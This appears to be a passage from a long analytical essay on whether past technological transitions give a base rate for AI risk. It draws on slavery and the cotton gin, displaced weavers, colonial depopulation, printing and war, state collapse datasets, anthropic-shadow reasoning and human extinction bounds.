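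Enslaved workers could not benefit from a boom like this by asking for higher pay or changing employers, as free workers can, so the extra value went to their owners. Owners also had more to lose by freeing people and more to gain by selling them to the new cotton districts. These sales often separated families. Acemoglu and Johnson note that higher productivity can even go with lower pay in economic models where employers can use force.

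The US Census Bureau's *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990* gives the number of people in slavery at each census:

| Year | Enslaved people | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,681 | – |
| 1800 | 893,602 | 28% |
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | 33% |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 29% |
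| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% |

The number of enslaved people rose more than fivefold, but we can infer little from this about how much the cotton gin contributed. The number was already growing fast in the 1790s, when the gin was only beginning to spread, and growth did not speed up lastingly afterwards. Most of the growth came from births, especially after Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. The free population grew even faster, so the enslaved share of all Americans fell from about 18% to 13%. The gin's effect is easier to see in where enslaved people had to live, what they had to do and how hard their owners fought to keep slavery.

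Bisno (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, observes that historians routinely say the gin started the cotton boom, and with it the internal slave trade and the seizure of Indigenous land, but that very few have studied the machine closely. Other causes were certainly important, including growing demand from British mills. Britain's yearly cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s.

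Plants and land also contributed to the growth of American cotton production. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) reports that cotton output grew sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860, while output per worker grew fourfold. These figures imply that the amount of labour used in cotton grew about fifteenfold. Half of the gain in output per worker came from moving workers between regions, and enslaved people were moved by force.

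Sources also disagree about why people picked cotton faster. The Searchable Museum attributes the increase to higher quotas and the terror of the whip. Olmstead and Rhode's *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, which uses the records of 142 plantations, attributes it mainly to new varieties of cotton. Both could have contributed, since owners could raise quotas when the plants became easier to pick.

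The most important cause was the law that allowed slavery. An economic historian's essay in Behavioral Scientist, *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, argues that cotton, unlike sugar, had no inherent technological link to slavery. If the United States had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have grown the cotton instead, much as they grew grain in Ohio and Illinois. Slavery already existed when the cotton gin arrived, and slaveholders were looking for profitable new ways to use the people they enslaved.

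These causes multiplied one another's effects, so assigning the gin a percentage of the blame would be a mistake. Slavery would have had much less room to expand inland without a cheap way to clean cotton, and the same machine might have made small farmers richer if there had been no slavery. A base rate should therefore count the gin together with the slave society that used it.

The measure of control suggested earlier does not capture the growth of slavery in this case. Enslaved adults had no say over their government in 1790 or in 1860, so the measure shows no change, even though the number of enslaved people rose by more than three million. A fair catalogue should record how many people live without basic freedoms, as well as whether anyone's freedoms have shrunk.

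Slavery also complicates the argument behind gradual disempowerment, which is that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. The cotton economy depended heavily on enslaved workers but treated them terribly, so being needed protects people only if they can also refuse to work, leave or vote.

### Did the later gains reach the people who had lost?

Optimists can accept all these losses and still defend the argument from past adaptation. David Autor and his co-authors argued in 2024 that economies keep creating kinds of work that nobody predicted. Mokyr and the economists Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth wrote in 2015 that British labourers' wages eventually rose to reflect their much higher productivity. Societies also changed their rules. Parliament limited child labour and working hours, unions gained legal protection, and most adults gained the vote. The descendants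 of spinners and weavers are vastly better off, and few of them would want their ancestors' jobs. Schneider himself says that hand spinning was unusual in how many people it employed and how quickly machines improved.

This reply is strong on whether a society adapts eventually, but much weaker on whether the people who lost their work recovered. Mokyr and his co-authors concede that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up.

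The reforms either did not cover handloom weavers or came too late for most of them. The Factory Act of 1833 stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine, but it did nothing for a weaver who worked at home. Parliament investigated the weavers' complaints in 1835 but never set the minimum rates of pay they had asked for. By 1862 only about 3,000 handloom weavers were left. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, when a weaver who had been 20 in 1806 would have been 81, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

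The Poor Law of 1834, which tried to restrict help for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, made things worse for the spinners. It came out of the commission whose survey had recorded many parishes without work for women. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

Those who came after the displaced workers did better, but by very different amounts. Young women in American cities found other work almost as soon as the operators' jobs disappeared. The weavers' children could get jobs in the growing mills, though real wages there hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. The loss of spinning work affected the spinners' daughters and granddaughters for much longer. Schneider thinks it may have helped to push women out of paid work in the nineteenth century, and British women's paid employment did not return to pre-industrial levels until the 1980s. Their families still shared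 in the general rise in living standards, mostly through men's wages.

A catalogue of past transitions should therefore have two entries for each group, one for the people who were in it when the technology arrived and one for those who would have joined later. Telephone operators would then count as a modest failure for the existing workers and a success for the later ones, and handloom weavers as a severe failure and then a slow success.

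The optimists' account fits enslaved Americans worst. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865, when someone who had been 20 at the invention of the cotton gin would have been 92. Emancipation took a civil war, after new kinds of work and ordinary reform had failed to bring it about. Anyone who counts the freedom of enslaved people's descendants as part of a successful adaptation should therefore also count the war among its harms.

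## Which collapses, conquests and wars belong in the count?

Blaming the cotton gin for part of a civil war raises the wider problem of which disasters to attribute to a technology. Wars, famines and conquests have been so common that some disaster followed almost every major invention. Counting them all would make almost every transition look like a failure, but leaving them all out would omit some of the worst things that technology has helped people do.

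Both sides can choose whichever standard of causal proof suits them. ITIF credits labour-saving machines and competition with the long rise in wages, though schooling, medicine and law probably contributed too. Anyone who accepts that claim but demands proof that a war would never have happened without a particular weapon is holding harms to a stricter standard than benefits.

### The same causal standard for harms and benefits

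A forecaster should use the same causal standard to attribute harms and benefits to a technology. That standard could be strict, counting only outcomes that would not have happened without the technology, or looser, counting any outcome the technology made substantially more likely.

Both standards compare two probabilities. Write *p*₁ for the chance of the outcome with the technology and *p*₀ for the chance without it. If the technology never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have occurred, the share of cases that are due to it is

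attributable share = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁.

Suppose that 50% of kingdoms that acquire a new weapon have a civil war within 50 years, and that 20% would have had one without the weapon. The share of civil wars attributable to the weapon is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Out of 100 such kingdoms, 50 have civil wars and 30 of those wars are due to the weapon, though nobody can tell which 30.

A workable convention is to require a share of at least 90% for the strict standard and 50% for the looser one. A technology then meets the strict standard if it made the outcome at least ten times as likely, and the looser one if it made the outcome at least twice as likely. The weapon in the example multiplied the risk by 2.5, so it meets only the looser standard. Historians can seldom measure *p*₀, so most of their verdicts will be rough.

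The description of the outcome matters as much as the threshold. The Thirty Years War, exactly as it happened, depended on printing, but it also depended on the particular kings who fought it. "A war that kills a tenth of a region's people" is a better description, because such a war could have started in many ways.

A forecaster also needs a limit on how far back to trace causes, because without one they could blame or credit almost any invention for almost anything. For example, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini found in *A time to print, a time to reform* that towns with mechanical clocks were 34–40 percentage points more likely to have a printing press by 1500. The press then helped to spread the Reformation, and they hold the clock responsible, directly and indirectly, for both printing and the Reformation.

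The table applies the two standards to three well-known cases, with some benefits included. The reasons follow.

| Technology | Outcome | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going ships | Population collapse in the Americas | Passes | Passes |
| Ocean-going ships | Forced export of people from Africa | Uncertain | Passes |
| Ocean-going ships | American crops in Europe, Asia and Africa | Passes | Passes |
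| Printing | The Reformation | Uncertain | Probably passes |
| Printing | Major religious wars | Fails | Uncertain |
| Printing | Mass-produced books | Passes | Passes |
| Iron weapons | Late Bronze Age collapse | Fails | Probably fails |
| New bronze weapons | Late Bronze Age collapse | Fails | Uncertain |

### Ocean-going ships

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* that the population of the Americas fell by 90%, from about 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. Nobody took a census in 1492, so they added up 119 published regional estimates in every possible combination and took the median total. Half of the totals lay between 44.8 million and 78.2 million. They did not try to judge which of the original estimates were better.

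The figure for 1600 is weaker, because it is the median of just a few published totals. Other estimates of the loss range from 40% to 95%. But even 40% would be comparable to the Black Death, which killed 30–50% of Europeans.

Disease caused most of the deaths. Smallpox, measles, influenza and several other diseases were new to the Americas, and each typically killed 30% or more of the people it reached. Because such losses compound, eight successive diseases that each killed 30% of those still alive would leave about 6% of the original population (0.7⁸).

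Conquest made the diseases deadlier. Koch and colleagues mention war, slavery, forced relocation and famine, along with a lack of healthy people to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Suppose, for example, that each of eight diseases would kill 20% of a people left in peace but 30% of a people under attack. The share who survived all eight would fall from 17% to 6%. Disease would be the immediate cause of death in both cases, but nearly two-thirds of those who would have survived in peace would die because of the conquest.

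Navigation was necessary for both the epidemics and the conquest. Norse sailors had reached Newfoundland in about 1000, but their visits were brief and no known epidemic followed. Regular crossings needed the better ships of the fifteenth century. Once these existed, even peaceful traders would have brought the same diseases, which often spread inland ahead of the Europeans. With ships as the technology, the depopulation therefore passes the strict standard. This holds even though someone else would have sailed if Columbus had stayed at home, because the test is whether the depopulation would have happened without the technology.

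A single entry for "the Americas" would hide large regional differences in population loss. The Maya population of Guatemala fell by 62–79% within 30 years of contact, well past the survival threshold suggested earlier. Coastal Peru lost only about 10% at first.

Ships also carried the Atlantic slave trade. According to estimates from SlaveVoyages, a database of about 36,000 voyages, 12.5 million captives left Africa and 10.7 million landed, so about 1.8 million died during the crossing. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017), who built the database, write that four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European before 1820.

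Nobody could have taken captives across the Atlantic without ships, so the strict test looks trivial here. A better outcome to test is how many people slave traders removed from Africa by any route. Nunn (2017), in *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, points out that traders were sending captives across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean before the Atlantic trade began. These older trades were smaller, but they could have taken some of the people who were shipped across the Atlantic. If they would have taken a quarter of them, ships would account for about 9.4 million captives, or 75% of the Atlantic total, which meets the looser standard but not the strict one.

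Guns were probably also partly responsible. *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) found that gunpowder imports and slave exports could diverge for a while but tended to return to a stable long-run relationship. This fits an old idea that raiders used guns to capture people and then sold the captives for more guns. The finding doesn't neatly separate the effect of guns from that of ships, since European ships brought the gunpowder and took the captives away.

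The harm to Africa seems to have lasted. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn found that the countries that exported the most slaves are poorer today. He used historical evidence and statistical tests to check whether places that were already poor had sold more people, and concluded that the slave trades caused some of the later poverty.

The benefits of ships can be just as clear, since potatoes and maize could not have reached Europe, Asia or Africa without them. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated in 2011 that potatoes accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's growth in population and urbanisation between 1700 and 1900. Most of the people who gained were not those who had died or lost their freedom, so these benefits need separate entries in the count.

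### Printing and the wars of religion

Printing reached towns at different times, which makes its effects easier to study. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) found that towns with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier draft (Rubin 2012) put the effect at 52 points in 1530 and 44 points in 1560. The press seems to have mattered most when the Reformation first spread, and politics mattered more later.

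Printers may have chosen towns that were already literate or independent, and those towns might have turned Protestant anyway. To deal with this, Rubin used each town's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg invented his press around 1450. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so nearby towns tended to get presses sooner for reasons that had nothing to do with religion. Rubin estimated the effect of the press using only the differences in adoption that distance predicted. The method would fail if towns near Mainz were more open to Protestantism for some other reason, such as the weakness of central government in Germany. He adjusted for several differences between towns, but such adjustments can't rule this out completely.

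Whether 29 points is a doubling depends on the starting point. A rise from 20% to 49% would pass the looser standard, while a rise from 50% to 79% would not. But comparing towns probably understates printing's effect on Europe as a whole, because people in towns without a press could still read pamphlets from elsewhere. Martin Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Overall, the Reformation probably passes the looser standard. The strict one is much harder to meet, since Rubin accepts that printing was not the only cause. For example, the Ottoman threat to central Europe led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers.

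The religious wars that followed are a step further from the press, and each extra step weakens the connection. Suppose that printing raised the chance of a lasting religious split from 40% to 80%, and that a split raised the chance of a major war from 30% to 60%. The chances of war are then

with printing: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

without printing: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42.

In this invented example, each step doubles a probability, but printing raises the chance of war by less than a third. Its attributable share is only 22%, so it fails even the looser test. Good evidence that the press spread Protestantism is therefore not enough to show that it caused wars.

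Europeans had also fought over religion before Gutenberg printed anything. The followers of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer, fought a series of wars from 1419 to 1434. In the Thirty Years War, Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden, so rivalry between states clearly mattered too. *Impacts of demographic catastrophes* (2013) puts the deaths in that war at 7 million, or 1.2% of the world's population. As with the Black Death, a world average makes the loss look small, though parts of Germany lost more than half their people.

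Claims about benefits are also weaker when they depend on a chain of causes. Economists have credited both printing and Protestantism with later economic growth. Rubin warns that if the press helped to spread Protestantism, these economists may have overstated the effect of either or both. The direct benefits of printing are much safer to count. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

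### Iron and the end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, the Hittite empire in Anatolia, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and many cities of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. The longest catalogue of general-purpose technologies also dates iron to 1200 BC, so a forecaster who went by dates alone would conclude that iron caused the collapse.

Iron weapons became common only after the Bronze Age collapse, which contradicts the theory in some older histories that invaders with iron weapons caused it by defeating armies that still used bronze. Some archaeologists have suggested that the collapse encouraged the use of iron by disrupting the long-distance trade in the copper and tin needed to make bronze.

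Robert Drews proposed a different military explanation in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993). He thought that infantry with javelins and long slashing swords had learned to defeat the chariots that the great kingdoms relied on. The swords were still bronze, so his theory doesn't depend on iron arriving early. It explains how raiders could have beaten professional armies, but critics doubt that chariots were so central to defence.

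In *1177 B.C.* (2014), Eric Cline argued that the collapse came from a combination of drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and internal revolt, whose effects spread because the kingdoms depended on one another for trade. The year in his title is shorthand for a process that took decades. If he is right, new weapons might have made the collapse more likely, but nobody has good evidence of how much. A forecaster should therefore list Drews's swords as "unresolved" and calculate the base rate both with and without that case. Leaving out every disputed disaster would bias the count towards success, because historians seldom agree about the causes of a collapse.

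### What the datasets of collapse can supply

In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) found little agreement on why societies collapse and noted that explanations often rest on an author's judgment of which events mattered. A large dataset could help estimate *p*₀, the chance that a state would have ended anyway, though it can't settle those arguments.

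In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to measure how a state's risk of ending changes with age. For each age, they divided the number of states that ended by the number that had lasted that long. If 200 states reach the age of 100 and ten of them end in the next decade, the risk for that decade is 5%. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age.

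The main sample had 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains that Scheffer and colleagues also checked their result against 291 political units from Seshat, a large historical database. Timothy Kohler, a team member, said that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Similarly, a new weapon might bring down an old state that would have survived it when young, so a fair comparison needs states of similar age.

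*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes an expanded version of the main sample, with more than 440 states. A state's "end" can be a complete collapse, a coup or a change of dynasty. The dataset does not yet record why each state ended, so technology is not coded as a cause. It also leaves out city-states and 30 societies whose dates or status as states were unclear, including the Maya and the Kingdom of Benin.

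Forecasters cannot get a success rate from the survival study, because it measures full lifespans and so includes only states that have ended. Counting the survivors would give a rate of zero. Forecasters could instead match the states with the dates when new technologies reached them. If states of a certain age normally had a 5% risk of ending in a decade, but a 15% risk in the decade after a neighbour acquired gunpowder, the share of that risk attributable to the neighbour's gunpowder would be (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ 0.15, or 67%. Forecasters would still have to check that the neighbour was not already growing stronger for other reasons.

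A second dataset, CrisisDB, covers 168 periods of crisis from prehistory to the industrial age. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) found that the consequences were largely unpredictable and did not tend to occur together, so there was no typical crisis. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), which summarizes an earlier draft of that paper, reports that about half of the crises involved civil war and only about 5% ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years.

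*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes the same data much more bleakly, saying that the vast majority of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. The two descriptions are compatible because civil war is far more common than collapse. Counting only collapses as failures gives a failure rate of about 5%, and counting civil wars as well raises it to at least 50%.

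These rates also cover only societies in crisis. CrisisDB leaves out quiet periods, so it can show how crises turned out but not how often a new technology led to one. Its table of outcomes, Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, has fields for epidemics, conquest and civil war but none for technology. Many outcomes are also marked as unknown, including 15 of the 21 for the collapse of Tiwanaku, an Andean state.

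Hoyer and colleagues include a few crises that societies averted. One was in Britain from 1819, where governments extended the vote and protected some workers. Another was in the United States in the early twentieth century, where reformers introduced safety rules and accepted collective bargaining. A count that includes collapses has to include these successes too. But Britain avoided collapse in the same decades that handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, so its success belongs in the entry for the state, not the one for the weavers.

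### When a society loses a technology

Lists of inventions also omit technologies that people once had and then lost. The best-known example comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians did not make bone tools or catch fish, though archaeologists have found that their ancestors did both.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky and improve on it, and a larger group has more chances of such luck. The average skill is stable or growing only if the number of learners is at least

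*N* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 0.577),

where *a* measures how much learners usually lose in copying and *b* measures how much their results vary. For a fairly easy skill with *a*/*b* = 7, the minimum is about 620 people. For a harder one with *a*/*b* = 9, it is about 4,550. Henrich put the Tasmanian population at about 4,000, so on these illustrative values the easy skill would last and the hard one would decline.

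Critics dispute both the model and the example. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the environment explains the complexity of people's tools better than population size does, since people need elaborate equipment mainly where food is hard to get. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2016 and were similarly sceptical. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing as an adaptation, because seals, shellfish and birds gave them more food for less effort.

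The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence of a failure to adapt. Aboriginal Tasmanians lived with their simpler tools for thousands of years. Within about 30 years of British settlement in 1803, violence and disease had reduced them to a few hundred people. That population collapse clearly crosses the survival threshold, and it counts as an effect of ocean-going ships.

### Were people better off after a collapse?

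Some scholars question whether the fall of a state should count as a failure. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that early states lived off grain taxes and forced labour, and that crowding made their subjects sick. When such a state fell, many people may simply have moved away. Archaeologists can easily see when palace building stopped, but scattered villages leave fewer traces.

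Luke Kemp extends this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force, and he argues that ordinary people were often better off after one fell. By one calculation that Kemp and his co-authors cite, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was about three-quarters of the maximum possible. Skeletons suggest that people in parts of the former empire grew taller after it fell. Kemp does not think people would fare as well after a collapse today, because states have nuclear weapons and far more people depend on complex systems for food.

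Other evidence from Rome suggests the opposite. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even fairly poor people had owned under the empire, became scarce in much of the west. Cattle also became smaller. Taller skeletons are compatible with a disaster, because a fall in population leaves more land and food for each survivor. This is the problem of replacement again, since the survivors' gains did not benefit those who died in the collapse.

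The American cases in Seshat's records vary just as much. After the state of Monte Albán in southern Mexico broke up around 900, the population of its valley kept growing, to its highest level yet. In the Copán Valley, during the collapse of the Classic Maya, the population fell from about 28,000 to 15,000 in roughly a century. The records don't show how many of those 13,000 people died and how many moved away, and any judgment of their welfare depends largely on that.

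## What changes when humanity as a whole is the unit?

If the unit is humanity as a whole, a forecaster only has to determine whether the species survived each transition. They don't have to trace migrants, because people who leave a valley are still part of the species, or decide which vanished kingdoms to include and how finely to divide the groups.

Humanity as a whole is also the best unit for questions about extinction or a total loss of human control, the end point of gradual disempowerment, because either would happen to the entire species. The ruin of the handloom weavers was terrible for them but never endangered humanity, so a forecaster who counted every such loss as a failure would overestimate the risk of extinction.

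Humanity has survived all 23 technologies in the longest catalogue, leaving out nanotechnology, which is too new to judge. That count includes the ocean-going ship, which led to the deaths of most people in the Americas. The 23 cases also all come from the history of one species, and many of the later technologies depended on earlier ones, so they aren't independent. And if any of them had ended in extinction, nobody would be here to compile the catalogue, though researchers who study natural disasters have argued about how much this matters.

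### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could kill all observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody can look back on because everyone died. The paper's examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the same reasoning would apply to a dangerous technology.

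Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out a simple version. Write *P* for the chance of a huge eruption in some period and *Q* for the chance that humans survive one. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

With his values of *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, we can follow the argument on 200 imaginary planets like Earth:

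1. The volcano erupts on 100 planets and stays quiet on the other 100.
2. Humans die out on 90 of the planets with eruptions and survive on ten.
3. That leaves people on 110 planets, only ten of which have had an eruption.

Survivors would therefore find an eruption on one planet in 11, or about 9%, and underestimate the true chance of 50% by a factor of 5.5. Deadlier eruptions would make the error larger. If nobody could survive an eruption, every survivor would find no eruptions in their past, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly wipe out humanity. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about how dangerous 23 past technologies were from the fact that we survived them.

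Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the argument. He estimates that it would usually reduce how long we should expect Earth to stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. But he also thinks it implies that human actions are more dangerous, because a catastrophe that would end all life may be long overdue and a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

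### Why survivors may not be misled

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors who use all their evidence will not underestimate the risk. The calculation above starts from a known rate of eruptions and works out what survivors will see, but a geologist has to infer the rate from the record. The geologist's evidence also includes humanity's long survival, which would be unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

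An example shows how the two effects combine. A geologist finds one eruption in the past 11 periods and knows that humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if it is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
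| There was exactly one eruption, given that humans survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors on a violent planet tend to find few eruptions, so a quiet record is compatible with a high eruption rate. But violent planets seldom have survivors after 11 periods, and this matters far more than the shadow. Thomas thinks that people who worry about the shadow neglect the top row.

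More generally, the probability that a planet has *k* eruptions in *n* periods and that humans survive them all is proportional to

*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*,

where *p* is the chance of an eruption in each period. The last factor does not contain *p*. Once the geologist has counted the eruptions, the fact that humans survived them provides no further information about how often they happen. The value of *p* that best fits the record is *k*/*n*, just as it would be for the share of heads in a series of coin flips.

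Thomas also considers whether it matters that a human geologist could never have found that an eruption had ended life on Earth. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian could have found that life had ended, but finds that it hasn't and reasonably infers that such eruptions are rare. The human has the same information about Earth, so should draw the same conclusion. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once the inhabitants know their history, the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about the risk.

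The reply rests on Thomas's disputed assumption that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Philosophers disagree about this in debating the "doomsday argument", an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from how many people have lived so far. Thomas argues that ordinary reasoning about a coin shouldn't depend on whether the result will change the future population. That seems right, and if it is, the survival of our species is evidence about past dangers.

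Ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem for catalogues of societies. Thomas compares two researchers studying the Mediterranean diet. One seeks out ten centenarians who eat it, and their long lives are little evidence for the diet because the researcher chose them for their age. The other picks ten young people who eat it, and all of them happen to reach 100, which is good evidence for the diet. A catalogue that starts with today's rich countries has the first researcher's problem, because it selects societies by how they turned out.

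### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Humanity's longest record of survival is against natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the yearly risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

*e*^(−*μt*).

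At a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000, a species would have only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A less demanding standard of proof or a longer record would give a lower upper limit on the risk.

| Record of survival | Chance of lasting that long at the limit | Limit on yearly risk |
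|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could distort these limits. Humans may have needed a long time to develop science, in which case anyone able to study the record would find a long one, whatever the extinction rate. The researchers found that this made little difference if science could have arrived early by luck. With a high extinction rate, most of the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, and their scientists would look back on a short history. The long record becomes uninformative only if science was almost certain to take nearly 200,000 years. The researchers consider that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making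 art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks they didn't need to correct for the delay, because our ancestors had to survive it however long it was.

The limits also fit other evidence. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids large enough to threaten human extinction hit Earth only once every several million years.

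These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, so they don't show that a new technology is safe. People have faced asteroids for all of those 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons only since 1945. Over those 81 years, the same formula and one-in-ten standard would rule out only yearly extinction risks above about 3%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then by his estimate the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their 1-in-14,000 limit.

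Technology can also make natural hazards worse. Modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this relies far more on speculation.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a good enough basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction. If that is right, humanity's survival of asteroids or steam engines can't justify a reassuringly low estimate either.

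### How many transitions of the largest kind?

If AI turns out to be as transformative as some people expect, very few inventions may have changed the world enough to be a fair comparison. That would weaken the case of an optimist who sets nature aside and points out that humanity has always invented things.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy has had three modes of growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

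| Mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because the model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. On this account, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. Writing, bronze and printing belong to the farming mode, and steam, electricity and computers are parts of a single transition to industry. That leaves two transitions, or three if we include the start of the hunting mode, which Hanson links to the evolution of human-sized brains.

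He then suggested that if the pattern continued, the next mode might arrive within a century and double output about every two weeks. He mentioned computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

The data are too thin to support much confidence in this. The series has only 54 points, and the figures for most of history come from population estimates. A different model, which adds four curves together and splits the industrial era into two modes, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. A later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor". *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth might instead have accelerated continuously, in which case there would be no separate transitions to count.

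Output is also a poor measure of how well people lived. For most of history, higher output mainly meant more people living near subsistence, so rapid growth under farming is no evidence that farmers lived better than hunters.

Counting two transitions or three makes little difference to the base rate. If each of three transitions had a 20% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 51% chance of surviving them all (0.8³). A perfect record over three cases is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk. People who expect AI to resemble electricity can draw on a longer list, but those who expect it to start a new mode of growth have only these two or three cases.

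### Other human species

Including other human species adds failures to the record. Around 60,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with at least the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small-bodied people of Flores in Indonesia. Only one of those four groups is left, a survival rate of 25%. The disappearances belong in a base rate for technology only if technology contributed substantially to them. Neanderthals are by far the best-studied case, and researchers still disagree about what happened to them.

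Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe. According to *Living on the edge*, the most commonly accepted explanation is that the two species competed for food and the newcomers had several advantages, including greater technical skill. Some prehistorians deny that the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe were superior.

*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 specialists and found that they favoured demography as the main cause of Neanderthal extinction, meaning roughly that Neanderthal populations were too small to last. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* uses models to suggest that inbreeding, the difficulties of living in very small groups and bad luck could have driven Neanderthals extinct even without a rival. But Neanderthals had lived in small populations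 for hundreds of thousands of years, so this explanation has to account for why they died out when they did.

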